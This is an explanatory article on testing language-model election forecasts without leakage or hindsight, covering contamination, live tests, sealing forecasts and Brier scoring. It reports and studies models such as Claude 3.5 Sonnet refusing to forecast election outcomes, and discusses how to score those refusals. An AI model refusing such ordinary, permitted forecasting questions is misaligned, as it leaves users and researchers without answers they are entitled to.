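# Testing language model election forecasts against polls, markets and fundamentals models without leakage or hindsight

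## What is being tested, and against what

An election forecast estimates, before the votes are counted, how likely each outcome is. Forecasters have long based these estimates on polls, economic conditions and betting prices. People now also get forecasts from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some ask a chatbot who will win, some give the model a search engine first, and some companies have a model imitate thousands of voters and add up the answers. Testing a forecast means comparing it with the result and with the other forecasts available on the same day. This is routine for a statistical model but harder for a language model, because the text the language model learned from may include the result.

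Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with training data that runs to June 2026, according to the model's documentation page, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Suppose someone asks it to forecast the presidential election of November 5, 2024, and it answers that Donald Trump will beat Kamala Harris. The answer is correct (Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226), but it isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because the training data includes nineteen months of news from after the election. A good forecast in September 2026 of the November 3 midterm elections would have been some evidence of skill, because the training data stopped four months before the vote and nobody yet knew who would control Congress.

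Published research has the same difficulty in less obvious forms. *GA-S³* (2025), which simulates social networks with language model agents, reports 309 electoral votes for Trump in 2024, very close to the real 312. But the paper came out after the election, so the number could have come from a good simulation or from a model whose data included the result. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states, and its main simulation used a version of Qwen-Max from April 2024, six months before the vote. It gave Trump six of the seven states, and he won all seven. This is better evidence despite the miss, although the researchers knew the result by the time they published.

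### Forecasts, polls and vote shares

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as Democrats winning a Senate majority. One election can rarely show that the number is wrong. FiftyPlusOne, a site that publishes polling averages and forecasts, says of its own model that candidates with a 70 percent chance should lose about three times in ten, and that a model whose 70 percent favorites never lost would be as faulty as one whose favorites always lost.

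A poll measures how people would vote if they voted now. *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes polls as "estimates, not forecasts". In Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien finds it odd to compare "a forecasting device with a preference-registering device", though people do it all the time.

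A vote-share estimate is a prediction of how the final vote will divide, for example that Democrats will win the national House vote by nine points. Readers easily confuse it with a forecast, because it looks ahead, and with a poll, because it comes in percentages. Rakich (2026), in *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*, gives the standard warning that a candidate at 51 percent in the polls may have a 75 percent chance of winning. If the opponent stands at 49, and errors in the margin follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the leader wins about three times in four. So when a chatbot answers "51 percent" to a question about a Senate race, the tester can't use the answer without knowing which quantity it refers to.

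### The rivals

Polls are the most familiar benchmark. Any one poll is noisy, so analysts average them, often giving more weight to recent or better polls and correcting for firms that lean toward one party. AAPOR's rule of thumb is that a poll's true error is about twice its published margin of error. Averaging does not remove an error that most pollsters share, and ABC News' *Will the polls be right in 2024?* adds that it also requires choices, such as which polls to include. In the last three weeks before the 2026 midterms, polls asking which party people would support for Congress had Democrats ahead by about 9 points. Ten days after the vote, Morris (2026), the analyst who built FiftyPlusOne's model, estimated that they were on track to win by about 14.

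A prediction market is an exchange on which people bet on events. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the largest. A share in a Democratic Senate pays 100 cents if Democrats win the chamber and nothing otherwise, so a price of 76 cents implies a probability of 76 percent, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who bet more money have more influence on the price, but they may not be better informed. The same paper treats markets as the most accurate source of probabilities. The midterms only partly support that view. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis in which markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the race and beat them only as Election Day approached.

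A fundamentals model is a statistical forecast that leaves out polls of the race. The modeler uses past elections to estimate how votes relate to conditions such as the economy, incumbency and presidential approval, and applies those relationships to the coming election. FiftyPlusOne's version forecasts each seat mainly from how it voted in the last two presidential elections relative to the country, with 80 percent of the weight on the more recent one. It also uses incumbency, whether the candidates have won office before, their shares of individual donations, and how far an incumbent has run ahead of the seat's usual vote. Such a model can cover House districts that never get a public poll, which are the large majority of the 435.

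Most election probabilities in the news come from poll-based forecasts, which turn polls, usually combined with fundamentals, into chances of winning. FiftyPlusOne also adds the ratings of professional race handicappers and weights each component by its past accuracy. By Election Day its House forecast is typically about half polls, 40 percent fundamentals and 10 percent ratings. It then simulates the election 40,000 times. Each run adds random errors to the predictions, some of them shared across the whole country, because polling errors in states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to go in the same direction. A candidate's probability is the share of runs the candidate wins.

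### Three ways of using a language model

In direct judgment from memory, the model receives only a question and answers from what it learned in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models this way on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions of all kinds. On the later questions, the four Claude models did slightly better than a constant forecast set at the average frequency of "yes".

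A search agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, searching and reading pages repeatedly before it gives a probability. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, put 287 questions to eight models with and without search, allowing up to 100 tool calls per question, and search improved the accuracy of all eight. But much of what an agent finds about an election comes from the polls, markets and models it is being tested against. Wheeler (2026) describes an example in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, a partisan newsletter piece. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model, and all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without that reading, six of the ten predicted a Republican win. One answer from each of ten chatbots is only anecdotal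 evidence, but it raises doubt about how much of the correct forecast was the chatbots' own.

Simulated voters are a language model's answers in the role of many individual voters, which the researcher adds up into a vote share. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's site Silver Bulletin, describes the simplest version, in which the researcher gives the model a profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, asks it the survey question, and repeats this a few thousand times with other profiles. Some companies sell the output as a poll. Silver Bulletin objects that this method collects no new information about voters, and that the result is a model's prediction of what a poll would find. That seems right, but simulated voters can still be included in a test as forecasts.

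Simulated voters produce a vote share, so polling averages are their natural rival, but the accuracy of both has to be measured against the result. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters biographies, memories of public events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulation put Democrats 18.7 points ahead for the House. The paper compared this with an 8.7-point lead in the polling average and treated the difference as a sign of leftward bias. Democrats were heading for a lead of about 14 points in the actual vote, so the simulation was nearly five points too high and the polls were more than five points too low. This does not vindicate the method, because the simulation covered a single week of the campaign and opinion may have moved afterwards.

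### Live tests and backtests

A language model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains nothing. Some developers publish two dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's documentation gives February 2025 as the point up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. A tester needs the later date. Li and colleagues classed every question that settled on or after June 30, 2025 as beyond the models' training, yet they list a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those models. Under their rule, a question that settled in October 2025 would count as unseen by Sonnet 4.6, even though its training data ran three months past that date.

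A forecast may use only information published on or before its as-of date, and information can come out well after the events it describes. Wang and colleagues give the example of British economic growth. The second quarter of 2026 was over on July 1, but the statistics office did not release its first estimate until August 13, so nobody forecasting on July 1 could have used it. Likewise, a forecast with an as-of date of October 1 may not use a poll whose interviews ended on September 28 but whose results were published on October 2.

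In a live test, the tester records the forecast before the election is decided and scores it afterwards. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard. The survey company Verasight ran one on the midterms. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes how its researchers froze simulated-voter forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote, then scored them next to the polling averages of the same day. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a stake in the answer.)

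A backtest estimates what a model would have forecast before a past election. It gives a result immediately, while a live test can take months. For example, when FiftyPlusOne backtests its statistical model on the 2018 midterms as of July 2018, the program uses only polls, ratings and fundraising totals that were public by then, and estimates its parameters only from the 1998 to 2016 elections. FiftyPlusOne acknowledges that only future elections can prove the method.

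It is easy to refit a regression on older data, but nobody can retrain a large language model that way on demand. A 2026 model tested on the 2018 elections therefore still has everything it learned about 2018, however the tester limits its searches. Wang and colleagues conclude that the as-of date must fall after the model's training cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four models in the current Claude line-up, so the 2026 midterms are the only US national election so far that a backtest of those models can use.

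### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions would have done better by forecasting 50 percent every time.

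The 2026 Senate election is a real example. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final chances of a Democratic Senate majority as 79 percent from FiftyPlusOne, 76 percent on Polymarket and roughly even from The Economist. Democrats won, so the scores are about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.25. FiftyPlusOne is Morris's own model, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Because this is a single event that happened, the ranking only shows who gave the highest probability, and a reckless forecast of 100 percent would have beaten all three.

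### Three routes for the result

Suppose a tester in December 2026 wants to know whether a model could have predicted on October 1 who would win a close Senate race. The model's training data may include reports of the winner, or later news that makes sense only if that candidate won, which is called training contamination. If the model can search the web, there may also be retrieval leakage, as when a page dated September shows a recent headline about the new senator in its sidebar. Hindsight selection occurs if the tester, who knows the winner, picks this race because it was an upset, or tries four wordings of the question and keeps the one that got the right answer. This can spoil a test even if the model has clean training data and no search tool.

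If the tester had asked on October 1 and stored the answer, neither the training data nor the web could have contained the election result. Hindsight could still have biased the test, because a tester with twenty stored forecasts can publish only the five that turned out well.

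## Running the test before the election is decided

The result cannot leak into a live test, but a careless tester can still collect answers that nobody can score or compare. Most of the work therefore comes before querying a model.

### Races and resolution rules

The tester starts by writing down every race in the test and the rule that will settle each one. For the 2026 midterms, a natural list is all 35 Senate races plus control of each chamber. If the list stays open, the tester can quietly add or drop races depending on how good the model's forecasts look.

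The resolution rule specifies which source decides the outcome and how to settle unclear cases. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a site that logged chatbot answers about the midterms every day, lists both Dan Sullivan and Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. among the Senate candidates, so "Will Sullivan win Alaska?" is too ambiguous to use. For "Will Democrats control the Senate?", the rule should specify whether independents who caucus with the Democrats count, and whether 50 seats are enough when a Republican vice president breaks ties.

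Candidates also drop out. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, had centered their questions on Joe Biden and Donald Trump when Biden left the race on July 21, 2024. They added Kamala Harris two days later and kept the Biden questions to keep their series continuous. Asking which party will win avoids most of this problem.

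If the tester plans to compare the model with a prediction market, the question should copy the market's settlement rule. Wang and colleagues matched 21 of their own questions to Polymarket contracts on the same events, but only two contracts settled under exactly the same rule as the question. The other 19 used a different source or treated postponement differently.

The question should also ask for a probability. Wheeler's ten chatbots only named winners. A tester can only mark such an answer right or wrong, so a chatbot that would have given Democrats a 51 percent chance of winning gets the same credit as one that would have given them 95 percent.

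### Model version, prompt, tools and number of runs

Next, the tester specifies exactly what will produce the forecasts. "ChatGPT" is too vague, because OpenAI can change the model behind it without telling users. Instead, the tester can use a programming interface (API), which usually allows requests for a dated version of a model.

In their 2024 study, Cen and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12. Where they could, they used the company's current version of a model instead of a dated one. Between October 2 and 3, OpenAI replaced the version behind the name GPT-4o, and the answers shifted. Using a dated version does not prevent every shift. On September 3, the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted together, including those of a Claude model pinned to a date, and the researchers could not explain it. They switched to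 a different Perplexity model that same day, so a change in their own code is one possible cause. A tester should log changes to the test software as carefully as changes to the models.

Cen and colleagues left out consumer chatbots. The apps limited how many questions a user could ask and personalized answers using earlier chats, so a clean test would have needed new accounts every day. The omission matters because most people get their forecasts from the apps. A tester can still study an app, but should describe the result as a test of the app on that day.

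Apps also come with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before the user's question and that can include news. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes the fact that Trump defeated Harris in 2024 and is the current president. Anthropic says its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 that describes events of June and July 2026 as having happened after the model's training data ends. In a live test such a passage cannot give away the result, but it can mean that the model has different information in the app than through the API. The tester should save the prompt if the company publishes it, and otherwise use the API with a fixed prompt.

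Tools need the same treatment, since a model with a search engine may not use it. Before the midterms, Anthropic ran more than 600 election prompts to see whether its models would search the web. Wang and colleagues found that, with the same allowance of tool calls per question, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 33 on average and Claude Opus 5.5 about four. A published test should therefore give the allowance and the number of calls made, along with the code that runs the agent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers which found that some did not describe that code.

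Even a limit on answer length can spoil the test. Cen and colleagues cut every answer off at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and many of their models with search used up the space restating the question. A short pilot on races outside the list would reveal this problem.

Finally, the tester fixes the number of runs. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and Cen and colleagues saw this even with the randomness setting at zero. A tester who can rerun the question freely may keep the run that looks best, perhaps the one closest to the polls. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested whether results chosen this way hold up on newer models. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on a series of models, using two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In more than 70 percent of cases, a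 combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model released.

Running each model five times per question and using the average as its forecast is a reasonable choice. Every model should get the same number of runs, because averaging tends to improve a forecast by itself. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each forecast four times and reported how much the runs differed, which is good practice.

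### Forecast dates and hours

Forecasts should get better as the election approaches, so a score is hard to interpret without the lead time. Ye and colleagues found that the average error of models with research tools fell by about a tenth between the first and the last third of an event's life, while the error of models without tools stayed flat. A model that answers only on the eve of the vote therefore has an advantage over a statistical forecast published in August.

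A simple schedule is to forecast 90, 30, 7 and 1 days before the vote, which for the midterms means August 5, October 4, October 27 and November 2. The tester has to choose these dates without knowing when news will break. Ye and colleagues replayed past events and favored dates on which market prices had moved a lot or many articles had appeared. That is a sensible way to build a difficult benchmark, but a live tester cannot do it because those dates are only known afterward.

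The time of day also matters. If the model answers at nine in the morning, a surprising poll comes out at noon, and the tester records the market price at six that evening, the market looks better because its price reflects a poll the model could not have seen. Wang and colleagues took the Polymarket price less than a minute before their forecast date. If a search agent works for half an hour, the tester can record the price at the start and end of the run and check whether the choice of price changes the comparison.

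### Saving and sealing the forecasts

The tester saves every answer in full, along with every search query and every page the model read, and records the time of each. Saving only the web address is not enough, because the page may change. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat a live search exactly, since search results change and pages disappear. Without the saved pages, a later reader cannot tell whether a good forecast came from reasoning about the race or from an article that quoted Kalshi.

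Saved answers can also be useful to others. Cen and colleagues released their full dataset, and Voting Monitor had collected 274,931 answers by November 1, 2026. But most of Voting Monitor's questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were about which candidate suits a voter with a given priority. In Ohio, the chatbots picked Sherrod Brown by a 23-point margin, while polls had Brown 4.6 points ahead. This gap doesn't show that the chatbots forecast badly, because they weren't asked for a forecast.

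To prove that the forecasts existed before election day, the tester can publish in advance either the forecasts themselves or a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash, and it will not match if the tester has changed even one digit. Publishing only the hash keeps the forecasts private until the vote, so that other models cannot find and copy them. The file should include some random text, because otherwise someone could work out a short list of percentages by hashing possible combinations until one matched.

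A hash that stays on the tester's own computer proves very little, because the tester can replace it. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes its own timestamps and hashes as "local records, not a third-party registry". Public registries such as AsPredicted and OSF solve this at almost no cost by adding their own timestamp. The registration should also say how many sets of forecasts the tester is sealing, so that readers can tell whether any stayed hidden.

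*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) shows how much a test plan can change even in a careful study. The researchers froze their plan on October 13, 2026, made 44 dated amendments, many of them prompted by early results or a review of the procedure, and froze it again on October 18. To meet a deadline, they replaced a planned live test with a test on a recent past period, whose prices were already public before the first freeze. They say that they did not look at the test prices before the final freeze, and that "this rests on our own records". Readers have to trust them on this, which would have been unnecessary if they had publicly registered the plan before a future event.

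### The scoring plan

The sealed file should specify which score to use, which rival forecasts to compare against, how to combine the four dates, and which model and prompt count as the main test. Suppose the tester runs three models with two prompts each. One of the six combinations will score best even if only luck separates them, and after the election the tester can easily misremember it as the main test.

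*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows the value of choosing the main model before collecting the data. It declared in advance that its main model would be one without extra training, and that two versions trained further on earlier surveys would be secondary. The main model passed four of six tests, while one of the secondary versions passed all six. Without the declaration, the paper could have presented the six passes as its main result.

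A tester can even commit to the wording of the conclusion. The electricity researchers, who were testing whether a model forecast better when it read official notices, decided beforehand that if more than half of the improvement came from moments without any notice, they had to write that notices could not explain it. An election tester could promise that if most of the model's advantage over the market comes from one state, they will say so in the headline.

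### When the model will not answer

Many of the models that Cen and colleagues tested in 2024 declined to say who would win. A typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "I cannot predict future election results with any certainty". The researchers presume that safety training caused these refusals. That fits the companies' public promises of caution about elections, but outsiders can't confirm it.

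Newer models still sometimes refuse to answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra answered all 287 questions when it had no tools and when it had both a news archive and web search, but only 265 when it had just one of the two sources. Refusals can therefore depend on the set-up as well as the question. Most refusals across their runs concerned politics, which made up only 33 of the questions, so a tester interested in elections could lose a large share of the data.

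The first remedy for refusals is to pilot the prompt, for example on a September primary, and reword it if needed before freezing it. Rewording it after the freeze for only the refused races would give different races different tests. In their template, Thomas and colleagues suggest a rule such as rerunning the prompt once with identical settings, then dropping the item or filling in a set value if the model refuses again.

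Researchers disagree about what to do with the refusals that remain. Wang and colleagues score each run on the questions it answered. Ye and colleagues replace an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes, which is 50 percent in a two-way race. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of trained forecasting agents, assigns the worst possible score. The choice can decide a ranking. Take a model that answers eight of ten races with an average Brier score of 0.10 and refuses the two closest:

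| Treatment of the two refusals | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.10 |
| Count each as a 50 percent forecast | 0.13 |
| Give each the worst score, 1 | 0.28 |

Leaving refusals out of the score rewards a model for skipping hard races. Giving them the worst possible score treats a refusal like a forecast that the loser was certain to win, which seems too harsh for a model whose developer has told it to stay out of politics. Counting a refusal as 50 percent is the best default, because a forecaster with no information would give that probability. But a model can still refuse a true toss-up without hurting its score, so the tester should also publish the number of refusals and compare the models on the races that all of them answered.

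### When the answers contradict each other

Cen and colleagues tried to get around the refusals by asking something else. They had the models predict exit polls, the surveys of people who have just voted, for all voters and separately for those who voted for Harris, Trump or Biden. These answers imply a vote share. Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of Trump voters, 30 percent of Harris voters and 48 percent of all voters will call crime important. If there are only two candidates, Trump voters must be 45 percent of the electorate, since 0.45 × 70 + 0.55 × 30 = 48. With three groups the equation is

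all voters = *a* × Harris voters + *b* × Trump voters + *c* × Biden voters,

where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For each exit-poll question, the researchers looked for the weights that best fitted a model's answers over the days of the campaign.

The weights varied from question to question, whereas a model with one coherent view of the race would give roughly the same weights each time. GPT-4o's answers about the federal government and opinions of Harris implied an electorate closer to Trump's voters, while its answers about education, immigration and climate change implied one closer to the voters of Harris and Biden. Some answers fit no electorate. When asked whether life would be better for the next generation, GPT-4o gave a lower share of optimists for voters overall than for any of the three groups, which is arithmetically impossible.

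This is good evidence that testers should not infer a hidden forecast from a model's answers to other questions. It is weaker evidence about forecasts a model gives directly, because guessing dozens of exit-poll percentages is harder and stranger than forecasting the result. All the models also date from before July 2024.

A tester can check direct forecasts for the same fault by asking about each side of a race separately. If the model gives the Democrat 62 percent and the Republican 45, the total is 107. Dividing by the total lowers the Democrat's chance to 58 percent, and Ye and colleagues do the same with market prices on questions with several options. The scoring plan should include this rule, and the published results should report how far the totals were from 100, since a model that often misses by seven points cannot support fine distinctions.

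### The price of waiting, and when a backtest will do

Money is not the main obstacle to running the test before the election. Cen and colleagues put the total cost of their study at $33,482, but they asked thousands of questions a day. A test of 35 Senate races on four dates, with five runs each, needs only 700 answers per model.

The larger drawback is the time a test takes, because new models come out in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, too late for a forecast 90 days before the midterms. Cen and colleagues kept their set of models fixed for consistency, which meant leaving out OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. By the time they published, a year later, GPT-5 and Claude 4 had replaced the models they tested. Models can also become unavailable during a test. According to the prompt that Willison quotes, Anthropic suspended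 access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after their release, and restored it on July 1. The registration should therefore name a substitute or give a rule for choosing one.

Live tests also provide few independent results, because a country holds few national elections and the races in each tend to move together. Ye and colleagues observe that nobody can recreate the conditions of a live test for a model that comes out later. If one model forecast the 2024 election live and another the 2026 election, comparing their scores would reveal little about which is better, because the elections differed in difficulty.

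A backtest avoids these problems. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on the same 230 past events and could score them immediately, and anyone can add another model next year. Most developers therefore use backtests to choose between prompts or search tools, rather than wait two years to learn that a prompt was badly worded.

Testing on past elections requires the tester to prove that nothing leaked, whereas a live test rules leaks out. A small leak may not matter much when comparing two prompts on the same model, because both benefit from it, although one may draw out remembered facts better than the other. A leak matters a great deal for a claim that a model beats the polls or the market, and only a live test should persuade a skeptic of that claim. Researchers have shown that live tests are practical, for instance with forecasts made before matches of the 2026 World Cup.

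A tester can also develop the method on past events and then run it live for a short time. *OracleProto* (2026), which compares the designs of several forecasting tests, notes that the developers of one system, AIA Forecaster, added a week of live forecasts to their backtests. A week is short, but if a system did far better on past questions than on live ones of similar difficulty, its developers would have reason to suspect a leak.

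Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow another compromise. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and a copy downloaded before the midterms cannot contain their result. A tester who runs that copy in December without search gets the forecast it would have given in October, as long as the prompt contains no later news, but hindsight selection is still possible.

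## When the model was trained on the result

A model can learn who won an election even if its training data never contains the test question. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, learned from nineteen months of text written after the 2024 presidential election. In that text, reports of Trump signing executive orders or nominating judges imply that he won, as do biographies of his cabinet secretaries and policy reports that mention which administration imposed tariffs. For a House race, a press release from the new member's office may reveal the winner.

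*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) attributes leakage to a common cause, since the events that settled the question also produced the later text in the training data. Searching that data for the wording of the question would therefore find nothing, even if the model were badly contaminated. The paper also distinguishes a memorized answer from leaked evidence. A model may never have read who won a particular House seat in Wisconsin, but if it has read that Trump carried all seven swing states, that is good evidence for raising the Republican's chances. A tester who only checks whether the model can name the winner would miss this.

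The problem also returns with every new model, because events still in the future for one year's models fall inside the training data of the next year's (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026, *HINDCAST*). The 2026 midterms are a clean test for Fable 5.1 but will not be for models whose training data runs into 2027.

### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

Testing a model only on elections after its published training cutoff may not prevent leakage. Developers publish that date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee that the model saw nothing later. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no date for some models. Others may give a date that covers only the main body of training text and not data collected later, such as users' preferences between answers, which can contain a little newer information.

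In one study's main example, researchers asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two met on November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not public until November 8, but the researchers note that newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, so the model could have guessed the summit date. The example doesn't prove that the training data ran past October, but it does show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information, because the same weights produced a denial under one prompt and the correct date under another.

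An app's system prompt can also contain the result, as Claude Haiku 4.5's does. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar prompt for a Claude model with a stated cutoff of November 2024, so anyone who backtested that month's election through the app would have given the model the answer.

A model's release date is a safe upper bound on its training cutoff, because a developer cannot train a model on text that does not exist yet and most developers do not change the weights of a dated version after releasing it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o therefore cannot have been trained on the result of that November's election, whatever its true cutoff. The relevant date is that of the exact version, not of the first model with that name.

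Paleka and colleagues also suggest starting the test period a few months after the model's stated training cutoff, which may be enough in practice and allows more questions. For elections, it is better to start at the model's release date. National elections are so far apart that the earlier start would add few tests, and the model could have been trained on the result of any election it did add.

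### Telling the model to forget

Another remedy is to give the model an instruction such as "use only information from before October 1, 2024". If this worked, testers could backtest any model on any past election. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested it on nine models with 477 yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model might have learned the answers. The other 276 had settled after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, asked each question three times and averaged the answers. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups of questions.

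Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48 percent of that advantage. It removed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, where it worked worst. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events such as elections is harder to suppress, which would make the instruction least effective in tests of election forecasts.

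Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped little. The three models trained specifically for reasoning kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other six (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score), although their written reasoning showed fewer signs of leakage. An automated check found no reference to events after January 2023 in 98.8 percent of it. A tester therefore can't rule out leakage by reading the explanation, though some leaks are visible there. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that came after the date it was supposed to stop at.

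The 48 percent figure is itself uncertain. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both groups, 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions were not much harder for people. But those people forecast within two weeks of each question opening. From January 2023, the older questions were at most fifteen months away and the newer ones at least two years away, so even a model that used no later information should have done worse on the newer ones.

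A comparison on identical questions gives firmer evidence. On questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Both models were told to use no knowledge from after January 2023, but DeepSeek's extra months of data apparently still helped it.

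Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in the explanations models gave for their forecasts. They split each explanation into single claims, checked when each claim first became public, and reran the model with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one moved the forecast. Even with a date limit in the prompt, claims from after the as-of date carried 5.2 percent of the weight in forecasts by Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that settled after all three models' training cutoffs, the shares were 0.6 percent or less. The method only counts what a model writes down, so these shares probably understate the leak.

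### Why better scores before the cutoff prove little

A tester who can't make the model forget the result might still look for contamination in its scores. The standard check compares the model's scores on questions that settled before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones, and treats much better scores on the earlier questions as a sign of memorization. Zhang and Stadie show that models without memorized results also fail this check.

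Researchers gave five leading models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only questions that had settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from forecasting sites and prediction markets. They scored each forecast by how far its Brier score beat the crowd's, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. The answers should not have been in the training data, so memorization should not have favored either half. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061.

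They attribute this to recency. If a model's training data ends in June 2026, it covers the candidates, the early polls and the state of the economy that spring. That information is more useful for predicting an August primary than the November election, and much more useful for November 2026 than for November 2028. Using it is legitimate, but it becomes less useful further from the cutoff, so it produces the same pattern of scores as memorization. When the researchers restricted all five models to the same questions, which settled between March and July 2026, the differences between earlier and later questions became too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.5's difference fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

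This experiment relies on the stated cutoffs being right. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model with a badly understated cutoff would have kept its advantage in the shared window. But if GPT-5.5's data ran a month or two past its stated cutoff of December 2025, the shared window would also have excluded the contaminated questions, so a little real leakage could have contributed to the original gaps.

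The mathematical argument does not depend on the experiment. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, and *m*₀ the score it would have earned on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation is *m*₀ − *m*. The tester can observe *m* but not *m*₀, and any value of *m*₀ from *m* up to 1, the worst possible score, fits the data equally well. If the model scores 0.05 on the 2024 Senate races, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.95. Testing on more races would estimate the model's average score more precisely but would not narrow that range.

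The tester can narrow the range by assuming something from outside the test. For example, if a model that had not been trained on the results would do no worse than answering 50 percent every time, *m*₀ is at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.20. That range is still too wide to tell whether the model beats a poll-based forecast. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out inflation, because the earlier questions may have been harder for the model and memorization may have hidden the difference.

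### How a half-remembered result changes the score

Zhang and Stadie use a simple model of how a leaked result moves a forecast:

*P* = (1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *Y*

Here *H* is the honest forecast, *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0), *P* is the forecast the model gives, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the leaked information pulls the forecast toward the outcome. *P* equals *H* when *w* = 0 and *Y* when *w* = 1.

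Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*) × (*H* − *Y*), so the leak shrinks the error by the factor 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error. If *b*₀ is the honest Brier score, the leaked forecast scores (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀, and the leak saves

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀ = *b*₀ × *w* × (2 − *w*).

Suppose a model that didn't know the result would have given the eventual winner of a Senate race a 50 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecast is weighted halfway toward the known result (*w* = 0.5), it rises to 75 percent and scores 0.0625, which is three quarters of the improvement from full recall. Even *w* = 0.3, which gives a forecast of 65 percent, produces about half the improvement. Most readers would see either forecast as a sensible judgment about a close race.

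The saving also depends heavily on how uncertain the race was:

| Honest chance given to the eventual winner | Honest score | Half-remembered forecast | Its score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0019 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
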